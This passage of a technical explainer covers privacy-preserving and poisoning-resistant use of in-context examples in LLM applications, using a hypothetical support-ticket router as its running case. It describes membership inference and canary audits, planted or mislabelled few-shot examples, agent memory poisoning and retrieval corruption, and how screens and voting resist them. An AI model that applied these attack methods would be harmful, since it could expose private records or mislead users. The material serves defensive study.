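The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. With ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, replacing one record can make an answer at most e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. Suppose the router would send a certain complaint to Returns 10% of the time. The inequality holds in both directions, so replacing one ticket in the store could raise that chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%. At ε = 4 the factor is 55, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000.

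The same inequality limits membership inference. An attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. If the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, they can find at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1, but up to 55% at ε = 4. Kulkarni's best attack found 64% of members at that false positive rate, so ε = 4 would have barely ruled out that result.

The guarantee normally covers one record, not one person, so for a customer with five tickets in the store, the limit is about five times ε. It also covers only what users can learn from the answers, so the company that hosts the model may still see every ticket.

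### A noisy vote among groups of examples

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known design. For a task with a fixed list of answers, it has four steps:

1. Split the private examples into groups that don't overlap.
2. Query the model once per group, with that group's examples and the user's input.
3. Count the votes for each answer and add random noise to every count.
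4. Release only the answer with the highest noisy count.

Each ticket belongs to one group, so replacing it can change only one vote. If it does, one team loses a vote and another gains one, and the noise has to be large enough to hide both changes.

Suppose the router has ten groups, and they vote 7 to 3 for Billing over Returns. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero and has a typical size set by a number called its scale. A changed vote moves two counts by one each, so a scale of b = 2/ε on every count gives a guarantee of ε, with δ = 0. Returns wins if the noise overcomes Billing's lead of four votes:

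```
P(Returns wins) = ½ × e^(−4/b) × (1 + 4/(2b))

ε = 1, b = 2:     ½ × e^(−2) × 2  =  13.5%
ε = 4, b = 0.5:   ½ × e^(−8) × 5  =  0.08%
```

This compares only the two leading teams. The router also has to add noise to the vote counts for Technical and Accounts, which are both zero. That raises the total error to about 17% at ε = 1 but makes almost no difference at ε = 4. If all ten groups had chosen Billing, Returns would win only about 1% of the time at ε = 1, so the noise does the most harm on tickets where the groups disagree.

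Wu and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ = 2√ln(1.25/δ) / ε. If δ is 1 in 100,000, σ is about 6.9 votes at ε = 1, and Returns would win the 7–3 vote 34% of the time. At ε = 4 it would win about 5% of the time. Gaussian noise is worse for this single vote, but researchers have well-developed methods for tracking its privacy loss over many queries.

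Wu and colleagues tested the design on GPT-3 Babbage, a small and now very old model, using ten groups of four examples for each query. The privacy budget covered 10,000 queries.

| Task | No examples | Noisy vote, ε = 1 | Noisy vote, ε = 8 | Vote without noise | One ordinary four-example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.6% | 75.5% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
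| Product reviews | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Types of question | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

Examples barely helped with the last two tasks, so those rows can't show whether privacy preserves their benefit. On the first two tasks, the noisy vote kept the benefit, and it even beat an ordinary prompt on news. A single prompt's accuracy on news varied widely with the examples it contained, and voting reduced that variation.

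### How the budget runs out

Each answer reveals a little more about the examples, and an attacker who sends the same ticket many times can average away the noise. The privacy losses from separate answers therefore add up. By the simplest rule, k answers that each have a guarantee of ε₀ have a total guarantee of k × ε₀. A router that used ε = 1 for each of 10,000 tickets a day would reach a total of 10,000 in one day, a guarantee too weak to protect anyone.

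A more careful calculation gives a lower total when each answer costs little:

```
total ε = ε₀ × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε₀ × (e^ε₀ − 1)
```

With δ at 1 in 100,000, a hundred answers at ε₀ = 0.1 have a total ε of 5.9 instead of 10. But with Laplace noise at ε₀ = 0.1, the router would choose Returns 45% of the time even though it lost the vote 7–3, so the choice between the two teams would be almost random. A hundred groups voting 70 to 30 would bring the error back down to 13.5%, but each ticket would need a hundred model calls.

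Wu and colleagues answered 10,000 queries with only ten groups because they had 8,000 private records and drew a random sample of about 40 for each query (ten groups of four, or 0.5% of the total). Using each record so rarely lowers the calculated privacy loss.

That credit doesn't apply to the router, because retrieval by similarity lets an attacker bring a chosen ticket into the prompt every time. Replacing one ticket may also change which others the software retrieves, and so affect more than one vote.

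One alternative is to give each record its own privacy budget and stop using the record once that budget runs out. *ScoreShield* (2026) describes a system of this kind for document retrieval that answered about 100 queries with a total ε of 10. The router receives that many tickets in less than 15 minutes. Only the records it retrieves would use up their budgets, but the most useful ones would probably run out first.

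The ε that a paper reports may therefore cover much less than a reader assumes. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private retrieval systems, that a privacy budget for one response doesn't limit what a stream of responses reveals. Two systems with the same ε may also protect different things, such as a record or a person, or let users see different outputs.

Agents complicate the accounting because a single task can involve many private calls. In an example from *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), an agent drafts four candidate prompts with up to eight private calls each. At ε = 0.025 per call, drafting accounts for 0.80, and later steps bring the total to 1.60. Retries and empty outputs count too. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls accounting for a whole session an open problem.

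### Private answers in free text

Voting requires a short list of possible answers. The firm's reply-drafting feature has no such list, and the model would probably word its reply differently for each of the ten groups of examples. Voting on one word at a time would work in principle, but every word would use up some of the privacy budget.

Wu and colleagues propose two ways around this problem. In the first, the software converts each group's reply into an embedding, averages the embeddings and adds Gaussian noise to the average. It then has the model write several candidate replies without any private examples, and releases the one whose embedding is closest to the noisy average. The private examples can therefore influence only which candidate the software releases.

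The second method counts how many of the replies contain each word, privately selects the most common words, and asks the model to write a reply using them. A customer's name that appears in one group's reply is unlikely to be selected, while "refund" might appear in nearly all the replies. Kulkarni's defence uses common words in a similar way but adds no noise.

The keyword method scored higher than the embedding method in both of Wu's tests, which used ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On questions about documents, a model scored 19 with no examples and 51 with one ordinary example. At ε = 1, the embedding method scored 38 and the keyword method 60. For summaries of conversations, the scores were 35 with no examples, 38 with embeddings, 40 with keywords and 43 with an ordinary prompt. The private scores on the document test required 100 groups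 per question and a privacy budget that covered only 100 questions.

Later papers build on both ideas. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the keyword method to retrieved documents. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) uses public examples to help cluster the embeddings of the replies under differential privacy.

### Synthetic examples made once and reused

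Another approach is to use the whole privacy budget before the application answers any queries. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023) use private records to generate artificial examples, and put only those in the prompt. Nothing anyone does with a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, a property called post-processing. The application can therefore use the artificial examples to answer any number of queries without further privacy loss.

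To write a Returns ticket for the router, the method would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of real Returns tickets and split it into groups that don't overlap.
2. Show each group to the model, along with the artificial ticket so far, and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.
3. Average the probabilities across groups, add noise, and keep the token with the highest result.
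4. Repeat with a new sample until the ticket is complete.

The method can limit the harm from noise by choosing only among tokens that are likely under the model when the prompt contains no private records. Each group has only a limited influence on the average, so an order number from one ticket has little chance of appearing in the output.

Tang and colleagues also tested examples that the model generated from an instruction alone, with no privacy loss. The results below are for GPT-3 Babbage with four examples. The last column shows the better result from two unprotected versions, one with real examples and one with artificial examples made without noise.

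| Task | No examples | Invented examples | Private synthetic, ε = 1 | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Types of question | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Film genres | 17.2% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Directors' names | 47.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 80.1% |

The synthetic examples kept most of the benefit on every task. But on news, examples the model made up on its own did at least as well, so those are worth trying first. They are less likely to be enough for the router, because they can't reflect a firm's private convention about refunds.

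The method also lets a firm write the synthetic tickets with an open model on its own computers and send them to an outside company's model, which would then never receive a stored ticket.

Four fixed examples won't cover hundreds of kinds of complaint. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) reports producing 100 to 1,000 times as much private text as earlier work of this type, which is enough for many-shot prompts. With that much text, the firm could replace its whole store with synthetic tickets and search them by similarity as often as it liked. This approach seems to fit the router's traffic best.

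The method still uses some of the privacy budget for almost every token it generates, and its results are worse than those of privately fine-tuning a model to write the text. Tokens that a public model can predict use none of the budget, which helps with structured data. Noise also tends to remove anything that appears in only a few records, so rare complaints, for which the router most needs examples, would be the first to disappear. Reusing old tickets when the firm refreshes the store uses more of the privacy budget.

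Quality varies as well, as the near-gibberish in Wen's combined defence showed. Several later papers try to improve the writing:

- *Data-adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning* (2024) changes how the noise enters the average.
- *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same groups throughout instead of drawing new ones for each token, which saves computation, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods on five tasks.
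- *DP-RFT* (2026) trains a model to write synthetic text by rewarding it when its samples resemble the private records, as judged by a noisy vote. The model never sees the records themselves.

### How accurate are the newer methods?

A plain vote throws away information. A group that is 51% sure of Billing counts as much as one that is 99% sure. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, query the model once per example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each answer. They limit how much any one example can contribute, then pick an answer at random in a way that strongly favours the highest total. They compared this with earlier methods on Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, with ε = 4:

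| Method | Private examples | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Tang's synthetic examples | about 100,000 | 79.8% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| Wu's noisy vote | 8 | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Wu's noisy vote | 25 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Summed probabilities | 8 | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Summed probabilities | 25 | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |
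| No protection | 8 | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| No protection | 25 | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

With eight examples, the new method came within 3 points of an unprotected prompt, while the noisy vote did worse than a prompt with no examples on two tasks. The paper's headline gain of more than 30 points applies to very small sets of examples. With 25 examples, the new method's lead over voting shrinks to about 2 points.

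Zhang's warning applies to this table. Romijnders and colleagues set the noise for a single answer, whereas Tang's synthetic examples cover unlimited answers with the same ε. For an application with thousands of users, the second row could easily offer the better tradeoff. The new method also needs the model's probabilities, which a commercial host may not supply.

In a separate test at ε = 1, the method lowered the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.57–0.94 to 0.50–0.54, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

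These methods all work on a model's outputs. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) instead applies differential privacy to the model's internal activity, where the privacy loss doesn't grow with the length of the examples. The method is mainly for images, each of which can take up hundreds of tokens.

### Testing the guarantee with planted records

A privacy proof applies to a system's design, but the software may not follow that design, and the proven limit on leakage may be higher than any attacker could reach. Auditors therefore attack the system themselves. They insert a canary, a record distinctive enough to detect, and measure how reliably they can tell from the system's outputs whether the record is present.

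Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, tried three kinds of canary: a string of random characters, a run of rare words, and a false statement such as that the sun rises in the west. In each trial, they put the canary among 20 examples with a probability of one half. They then sent a query designed to make the model's answer depend on whether the canary was present, and used the answer to guess whether it was. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1.

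The success of the guesses gives a lower bound on the true ε, since a system with a smaller ε couldn't have leaked so much:

```
measured ε = the larger of  ln(TPR / FPR)  and  ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))
```

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the auditor detects 90% of the canaries and raises a false alarm in 10% of the trials without a canary, both terms equal ln 9, or about 2.2. Ignoring δ and sampling error, this result would disprove a claim of ε = 1 but be consistent with ε = 4.

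Defences that rely on instructions did not hide the canary. It stayed fully detectable on all three models, both when the model was told not to disclose its examples and when GPT-5 checked each answer for leaked examples. The GPT-5 check did stop an ordinary attempt to make the model print its prompt, but the canary query needs only a harmless-looking label in reply, which contains no leaked example for the check to find. These results demonstrate only membership inference, and don't show that a stranger could read the tickets.

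For the formal defences, Choi and colleagues tested Wu's noisy vote and embedding method with ten groups of two examples. Across four datasets and three models, the measured leakage was:

| Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 |
| No noise | 2.18–2.81 |

The measured leakage never exceeded the claimed limit. Choi and colleagues suggest that the widening gap between the two may mean that splitting examples into groups protects them more than the theory predicts. That may be partly true, since the gap closed when they used a single group. But the audit could hardly have measured much more leakage. They fixed the false positive rate at 10%, so to measure an ε of 8 they would have had to miss fewer than one canary in 3,000, and their standard test had only 100 queries, too few to establish such a low rate.

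Choi and colleagues also conclude that existing defences either leak completely or damage performance badly. At a measured ε of about 0.4, the noisy vote had regained most of the accuracy it could, and it then levelled off below the accuracy of an unprotected prompt. The embedding method hardly improved as ε rose. Much of the loss therefore comes from the methods' design rather than the noise. Each group has two examples instead of 20, and the embedding method can release only replies written without any examples.

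The two studies made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues compared groups of four examples with an ordinary prompt of four, while Choi and colleagues compared groups of two with a prompt of all 20. Choi's comparison is closer to the choice facing a firm with few records. A firm with thousands of records can form many groups with enough examples in each, and should do better than Choi's results suggest.

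### Does it help that users see only the final answer?

Defenders of these methods can object that the audit assumes too much access. Choi and colleagues looked at the noisy vote counts or the noisy average embedding, but a real user sees only the winning label or the finished text. Under differential privacy's post-processing property, hiding these intermediate values can't increase the leakage and might reduce it. The auditor also designs both the record and the query, and an ordinary complaint about boots would be harder to detect than 64 random characters.

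The first objection is weak, because hiding the counts gave almost no extra protection against a well-designed attack when Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested this in *SnapAudit*. They audited the noisy vote on news topics, using either the noisy counts or the final label alone. At a claimed ε of 4, they measured 3.95 from the counts and 3.93 from the label. At ε = 1, the figures were 0.95 and 0.94. They could measure this precisely because they saved the model's answers and simulated the noise 400,000 times, which takes far less computation than querying the model again for each trial. At ε = 8, they measured 7.88 from the label, which suggests that much of the gap in Choi's results came from the limits of that audit.

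The second objection is a fair description of typical risk, but the guarantee of differential privacy covers every record, including the most unusual one in the store. A ticket with a rare name and a long order number resembles a canary.

Xia and colleagues also found errors in the published methods. Wu's formula for Gaussian noise gives too little noise when ε is large, and they measured an ε of 17.3 where the method claimed 16. The difference matters little in practice, because even an ε of 16 allows one record to make an answer millions of times as likely. The embedding method had a more serious flaw when it used a single group, though few people would run it that way. Its measured ε was then about 13, against a claimed 8.

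A simple programming mistake could weaken privacy at more ordinary settings. Xia and colleagues deliberately gave the noise generator the variance, σ², instead of the standard deviation, σ. At a claimed ε of 8, σ was 0.85, so squaring it made the noise too small, and the measured ε rose to 9.6. At a small ε, σ is greater than 1, so the same mistake adds too much noise and harms only accuracy, and a developer who tested the software only at ε = 1 would find no privacy violation.

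## Which defences stop tampered examples from doing harm?

Differential privacy also gives some protection against tampering, because it limits how far one record can change an answer, but the limit loosens quickly as more records are planted. At ε = 1, three planted tickets could make an answer about 20 times as likely. Other defences target tampering directly, and a firm can apply them when a record enters the store, when the software picks examples, while the model is answering, or after it has answered.

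### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to control who can write to the example store. In the ticket router, closed tickets would go into a queue, and someone at the firm would approve each one before it became an example. If a check takes 20 seconds, reviewing all 1,000 stored tickets takes less than six hours. Reviewing all 10,000 tickets that arrive each day would take about 56 hours daily, but the firm doesn't need most of them as examples. It could review a small sample, plus any complaint of a kind not yet in the store.

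A reviewer who knows the firm's conventions will catch most wrong labels. Altered wording is harder to spot, since in one study human annotators judged nearly all of the successful alterations to be fluent. A remark planted in half a dozen Returns tickets stands out only if the reviewer sees those tickets together, so the review queue should show each candidate ticket beside the most similar ones already in the store.

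According to Dash and colleagues, the simplest first line of defence is to set narrow rules about what an agent may save. The router, for example, could be allowed to save only a ticket's text and one of the four team names. Giving each tenant a separate store also helps, because a dishonest employee at one tenant could then affect only that tenant's tickets.

Each record should also show who submitted it, who chose the label and who approved it. If a tenant turns out to be a fraudster, the firm can then delete everything that tenant submitted, and any saved replies that the model copied from it. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed by Help Net Security, advises companies to track where AI memories come from, give them expiry dates, require explicit authorisation and prepare to quarantine bad ones quickly. Expiry dates are less selective than deleting by tenant, because they also remove honest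 examples of rare complaints, which are the hardest to replace.

A record's origin can get lost when an agent rewrites it. If an agent summarises a stranger's ticket and saves the summary as its own work, the summary may appear to come from a trusted source. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites Louck's proof that defences based on a record's content or history fail when rewriting hides the origin in this way. The software therefore has to record the origin when the text first arrives and keep it attached to every later version.

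### Can software do the reviewing?

Several proposals replace the human reviewer with automatic scoring. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan of Forcepoint, the security company behind the travel-booking scenario, proposes giving each new memory a risk score. Wording such as "remember this" adds 30 points, an unfamiliar contact or web domain adds 30, a conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as payment instructions adds 20. The source's reputation also affects the score. The software can reject or quarantine a high-scoring memory, mark it as untrusted, or ask the user to confirm it.

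Faizan reports no evaluation of this idea, only a short simulation with one invented web page. The simulation uses cruder rules than the proposal. It adds 25 points for each of four kinds of suspicious wording and another 25 if no user has confirmed the memory, and it blocks anything that reaches 50. "I was charged twice for my order", falsely labelled Returns, would score 25 and pass. An honest ticket that said "Please contact me about my refund" would score 50, because of the word "contact", and be blocked. Faizan wrote the rules to catch planted facts, so a firm would have to change them a lot before using them on examples. The proposal's check for conflicts is more promising, because a similar check could compare a ticket's team with those of its nearest neighbours.

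*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests a more elaborate system, AM-Sentry, on agents that handle email. In its middle setting, a language model gives each candidate memory four scores between 0 and 1, and the software combines them:

```
usefulness    = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust    (must be above 0.4)
vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)            (must be below 0.6)
```

An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a workflow 0.7 and a fact 0, while an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the software rejects it. A workflow from the same email scores 0.56, and the software accepts it if the model rates it as useful enough. A few-shot example is more like a workflow than an instruction, so this setting could easily admit a planted one. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still let in 70–84%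 of malicious memories.

The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model, which looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. It admitted an average of 15% of malicious memories with three of the four models tested, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. A further check at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. Without any defence, about 60% of the attacks changed the agent's behaviour. Answer quality usually fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the test covered one simulated working week.

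Automatic checks can also give harmful examples the highest trust score. Sunil and colleagues used trust scores to protect a health-record agent that reuses its memories as few-shot examples. The same model ran the agent and judged which memories to save. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates that reached this check, so the agent gained no new examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 and gave each the maximum score, but 54 of those 82 contained the attacker's instructions. A second trust check at retrieval would have passed all 54, because it relied on the same scores.

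Karunanidhi tested screening against 360 false statements that, unlike those attacks, contained no instructions. They were written as ordinary conversation, and one claimed that a user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. The screening software, part of Karunanidhi's own product, caught 83% of the hidden commands in a separate test but refused none of the false statements. These made up only 1.2% of the agent's memory, but the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%.

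A mislabelled ticket is like those statements because nothing in its text shows that the label is wrong. The software needs outside information to detect the error, such as the firm's written rules or tickets that staff have already checked. A model used as a screen doesn't have this information unless the firm supplies it.

### Checks when the software picks examples

The software could also favour trusted sources when it selects examples. Karunanidhi's product ranks each memory by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of its source, along with a few smaller factors. An untrusted memory beats a trusted one if its lead in similarity is larger than

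```
trust weight × difference in trust ÷ similarity weight

original setting:   0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175
stronger setting:   0.35 × 0.7 ÷ 0.45 = 0.544
```

The false statements resembled the questions so closely that they scored 0.32 higher than the genuine answers. As a result, the original setting made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 31.7%. The stronger setting raised accuracy to 47.5%, but only by excluding almost all untrusted memories. This setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4% when there was no attack but the genuine answers came from an untrusted source.

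The router would have a similar problem. Members of the public write all of its tickets, so ranking by who wrote them would either change nothing or favour the few examples the developers wrote. Ranking by who approved each ticket would make more sense.

Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of the prompt that untrusted memories can fill, but hasn't built such a system. The router could similarly take no more than one of its four examples from any one tenant, or from any one customer if each tenant has its own store. An attacker with a single account could then get only one bad ticket into the four, which would barely change an ideal reasoner's conclusion if the other three were good examples of the same complaint. The cap would help less with a rare complaint, where the attacker's ticket might be the only relevant one, and it wouldn't stop someone with several accounts.

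Screening for unusual text has worked poorly, at least on training data, where researchers have tested it more. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 genuine ones, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most versions of these screens found none of the poisoned examples.

 

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter strict enough to catch 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than removing samples at random.

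Paraphrasing every example can undo some alterations even if nobody has detected them. When GPT-4 paraphrased film reviews that ICLPoison had altered, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% if the attacker had added stray tokens, but only from 19% to 52% if the attacker had swapped in synonyms. When the reviews had not been altered, paraphrasing them lowered accuracy from 89% to 83%.

Tampered examples with correct labels pass many of these screens because each one looks normal by itself, and the harm comes from particular words or from a pattern that several examples share.

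Measuring an example's effect on the answers avoids some of this difficulty. *TICDA* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables. It fits a simple formula to the model's internal representations of the examples, then calculates how the error on a question would change if one example counted slightly more. When the question is the example itself, the result is

```
self-influence = h × r²
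```

where r is the gap between the example's label and the formula's prediction, and h measures how strongly the example affects its own prediction. Suppose two tickets have the same h, but the gap is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The first then scores 81 times as high, which suggests that its label is wrong. An altered ticket with the correct label would probably have a small gap and escape notice.

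*TICDA* also measures each example's average effect on test questions with known answers, so that a developer can remove the most harmful examples. This could catch a correctly labelled example that lowers accuracy in general. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the test questions are unlikely to contain the attacker's chosen feature.

Screens also process ordinary traffic, where their mistakes can go unnoticed. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on conversations without attacks. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Running all four increased token use by 4.5%. But one defence, which used a model to judge each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. A blind audit of 50 sampled removals found good reason for only 2. The model had judged each memory without seeing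 the question or the conversation it came from. A firm should therefore check what its screen removes as well as whether accuracy falls.

### Answering from separate groups

Voting can limit the harm from planted examples without identifying them. The software can have separate groups of examples vote, as in the private methods, but without adding noise.

Suppose ten groups would vote 7 to 3 for Billing over Returns, and an attacker completely controls the vote of any group that contains a planted ticket. In the worst case, every poisoned group is one that would otherwise have chosen Billing:

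| Poisoned groups | Votes for Billing | Votes for Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | Billing |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Billing |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Returns |

Each poisoned group cuts the lead by two, so a 7-to-3 majority for Billing always withstands one poisoned group but withstands two only if ties go to Billing. A 10-to-0 vote would withstand four. Complaints on which the honest groups disagree are therefore the easiest to attack.

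How many groups an attacker can reach depends on how the software chooses the tickets. Suppose the attacker has planted ten of the 1,000 tickets and each group contains four. If the software draws the 40 tickets at random, the chance of drawing three or more planted ones is about 0.6%. If it takes the 40 tickets most similar to the new complaint, all ten could be among them, each in a different group. Putting all tickets from one tenant in the same group would limit an attacker with only one tenant account to one group.

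Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for retrieved documents in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer provably stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of documents. On 100 multiple-choice questions, with one bad document among ten, a majority vote achieved certified accuracy of 71% with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama 2 7B. Without an attack, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly with the vote and 79% when it received all the documents together. The vote needed ten calls instead of one but took only 1.63 times as long, because each call handled a single document.

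The guarantee was much weaker for short written answers, where certified accuracy was 26–38%, and it disappeared when five of the ten documents were bad. The models are old, but the counting argument applies to any model. The accuracy may not carry over to tickets, because a single document can contain the whole answer to a question, whereas a small group of tickets may be too few to show the firm's convention.

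Later methods try to make better use of the documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. It proves that a malicious document becomes very unlikely to enter that set as the number of documents grows, provided the software rarely misjudges contradictions. This method would work less well for the router, because a planted ticket with a correct label contradicts nothing. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small subsets of the retrieved texts and combines the results. In its standard test, one of eight texts was poisoned.

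### Adding good examples and marking the others

Another approach is to outnumber the bad examples with clean ones. *ICLShield* (2025) adds clean examples to a prompt that may contain a backdoor, selecting some for their similarity to the existing examples and others for the model's high confidence on them. An earlier paper, *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023), uses clean examples against backdoors that an attacker planted in the model itself during training.

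The Bayesian calculation shows why this could work. With three mislabelled double charges and one correctly labelled one in the prompt, the odds are 9 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Adding two more correctly labelled ones changes the odds to 9 to 1 against the attacker. Real models may not follow this calculation exactly, because they give some examples more weight than others. The firm also needs examples that it knows an attacker hasn't touched. If it has enough of these for every kind of complaint, it could use only those.

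Developers put tags around examples to show the model which part of the prompt they occupy, but the tags don't show whether an example can be trusted. If an attacker's ticket is in the store, the software gives it the same tags as an honest one, which mark it as something to imitate. A ticket could also contain the closing tag, making the text after it look like part of the developer's instructions, so the software should remove or disguise any tags in stored text.

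Labelling an example "unverified" might reduce its influence, but isn't guaranteed to. The instruction to put safety first wouldn't help here either, because it gives the router no information about which team handles refunds.

### Limiting the damage after the answer

Software outside the model can check an answer before the application acts on it. Limiting the router to its four team names stops a planted example from making it return anything else, but the example can still make it choose "Returns" when another team is correct. Checking the format therefore does little against the attacks most likely to affect a classifier.

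Checks against independent records can do more to prevent harm. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that the agent can't change to check any claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The firm that uses the router could similarly wait to pay a refund until its Returns team confirms that the customer has sent something back. The complaint might still go to the wrong team, but the fraudster wouldn't get the money.

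Restricting what the application can do is useful for the same reason. A system that writes database queries can use a read-only account, so no example can lead it to delete data. Dash and colleagues recommend checking stored memories against the actions an agent is allowed to take and the outside addresses it may contact. These limits don't make the answers correct, and Karunanidhi points out that a related kind of control doesn't help when an agent is relying on false information.

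When someone notices a wrong answer, the firm has to find the example that caused it. If the router logs the four tickets in each prompt, a developer can rerun the prompt four times, leaving out a different ticket each time, and see when the answer changes. This may fail if two planted tickets lead to the same wrong answer, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

Longer prompts need faster methods, such as *TracLLM* (2025), which finds the texts that contributed most to an answer, and *AttnTrace* (2025), which does so using the model's attention weights. When attackers had planted many texts, *TracLLM* removed the five most influential and repeated the search until the answer changed. About 93% of the texts it identified were malicious, and it found 80% of the malicious ones. Removing the identified texts cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Both methods need a known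 bad answer, so they help more with cleaning up after an attack than with detecting one.

### What would the firm lose by not retrieving examples?

The firm could avoid much of this work by using no examples, or only a fixed set that its staff have reviewed. In the CHESS experiment on database queries, switching from retrieved examples to fixed ones would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and using no examples would have lowered it by about 10. In the small test on insurance tickets, an application very similar to the router, accuracy was 20 points lower without examples. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but nobody seems to have measured this on tasks that depend on a firm's private conventions.

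For comparison, altering a tenth of the store lowered Llama2-7B's score by about 7 points in the ICLPoison tests. The tasks and models were different, so this is only a rough guide, but an attack of that size could plausibly cancel the advantage of retrieving examples over using a fixed set. An attack on one rare complaint would barely change the average but could still be worthwhile for a fraudster.

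A fixed set of examples stops text submitted through the support form from reaching other customers' prompts. It doesn't protect against a dishonest developer or a bad example copied from a public template. The firm could instead keep retrieval but search only tickets that its staff have approved. This would preserve most of the accuracy, and the main drawback would be a delay before the router could learn from a new kind of complaint.
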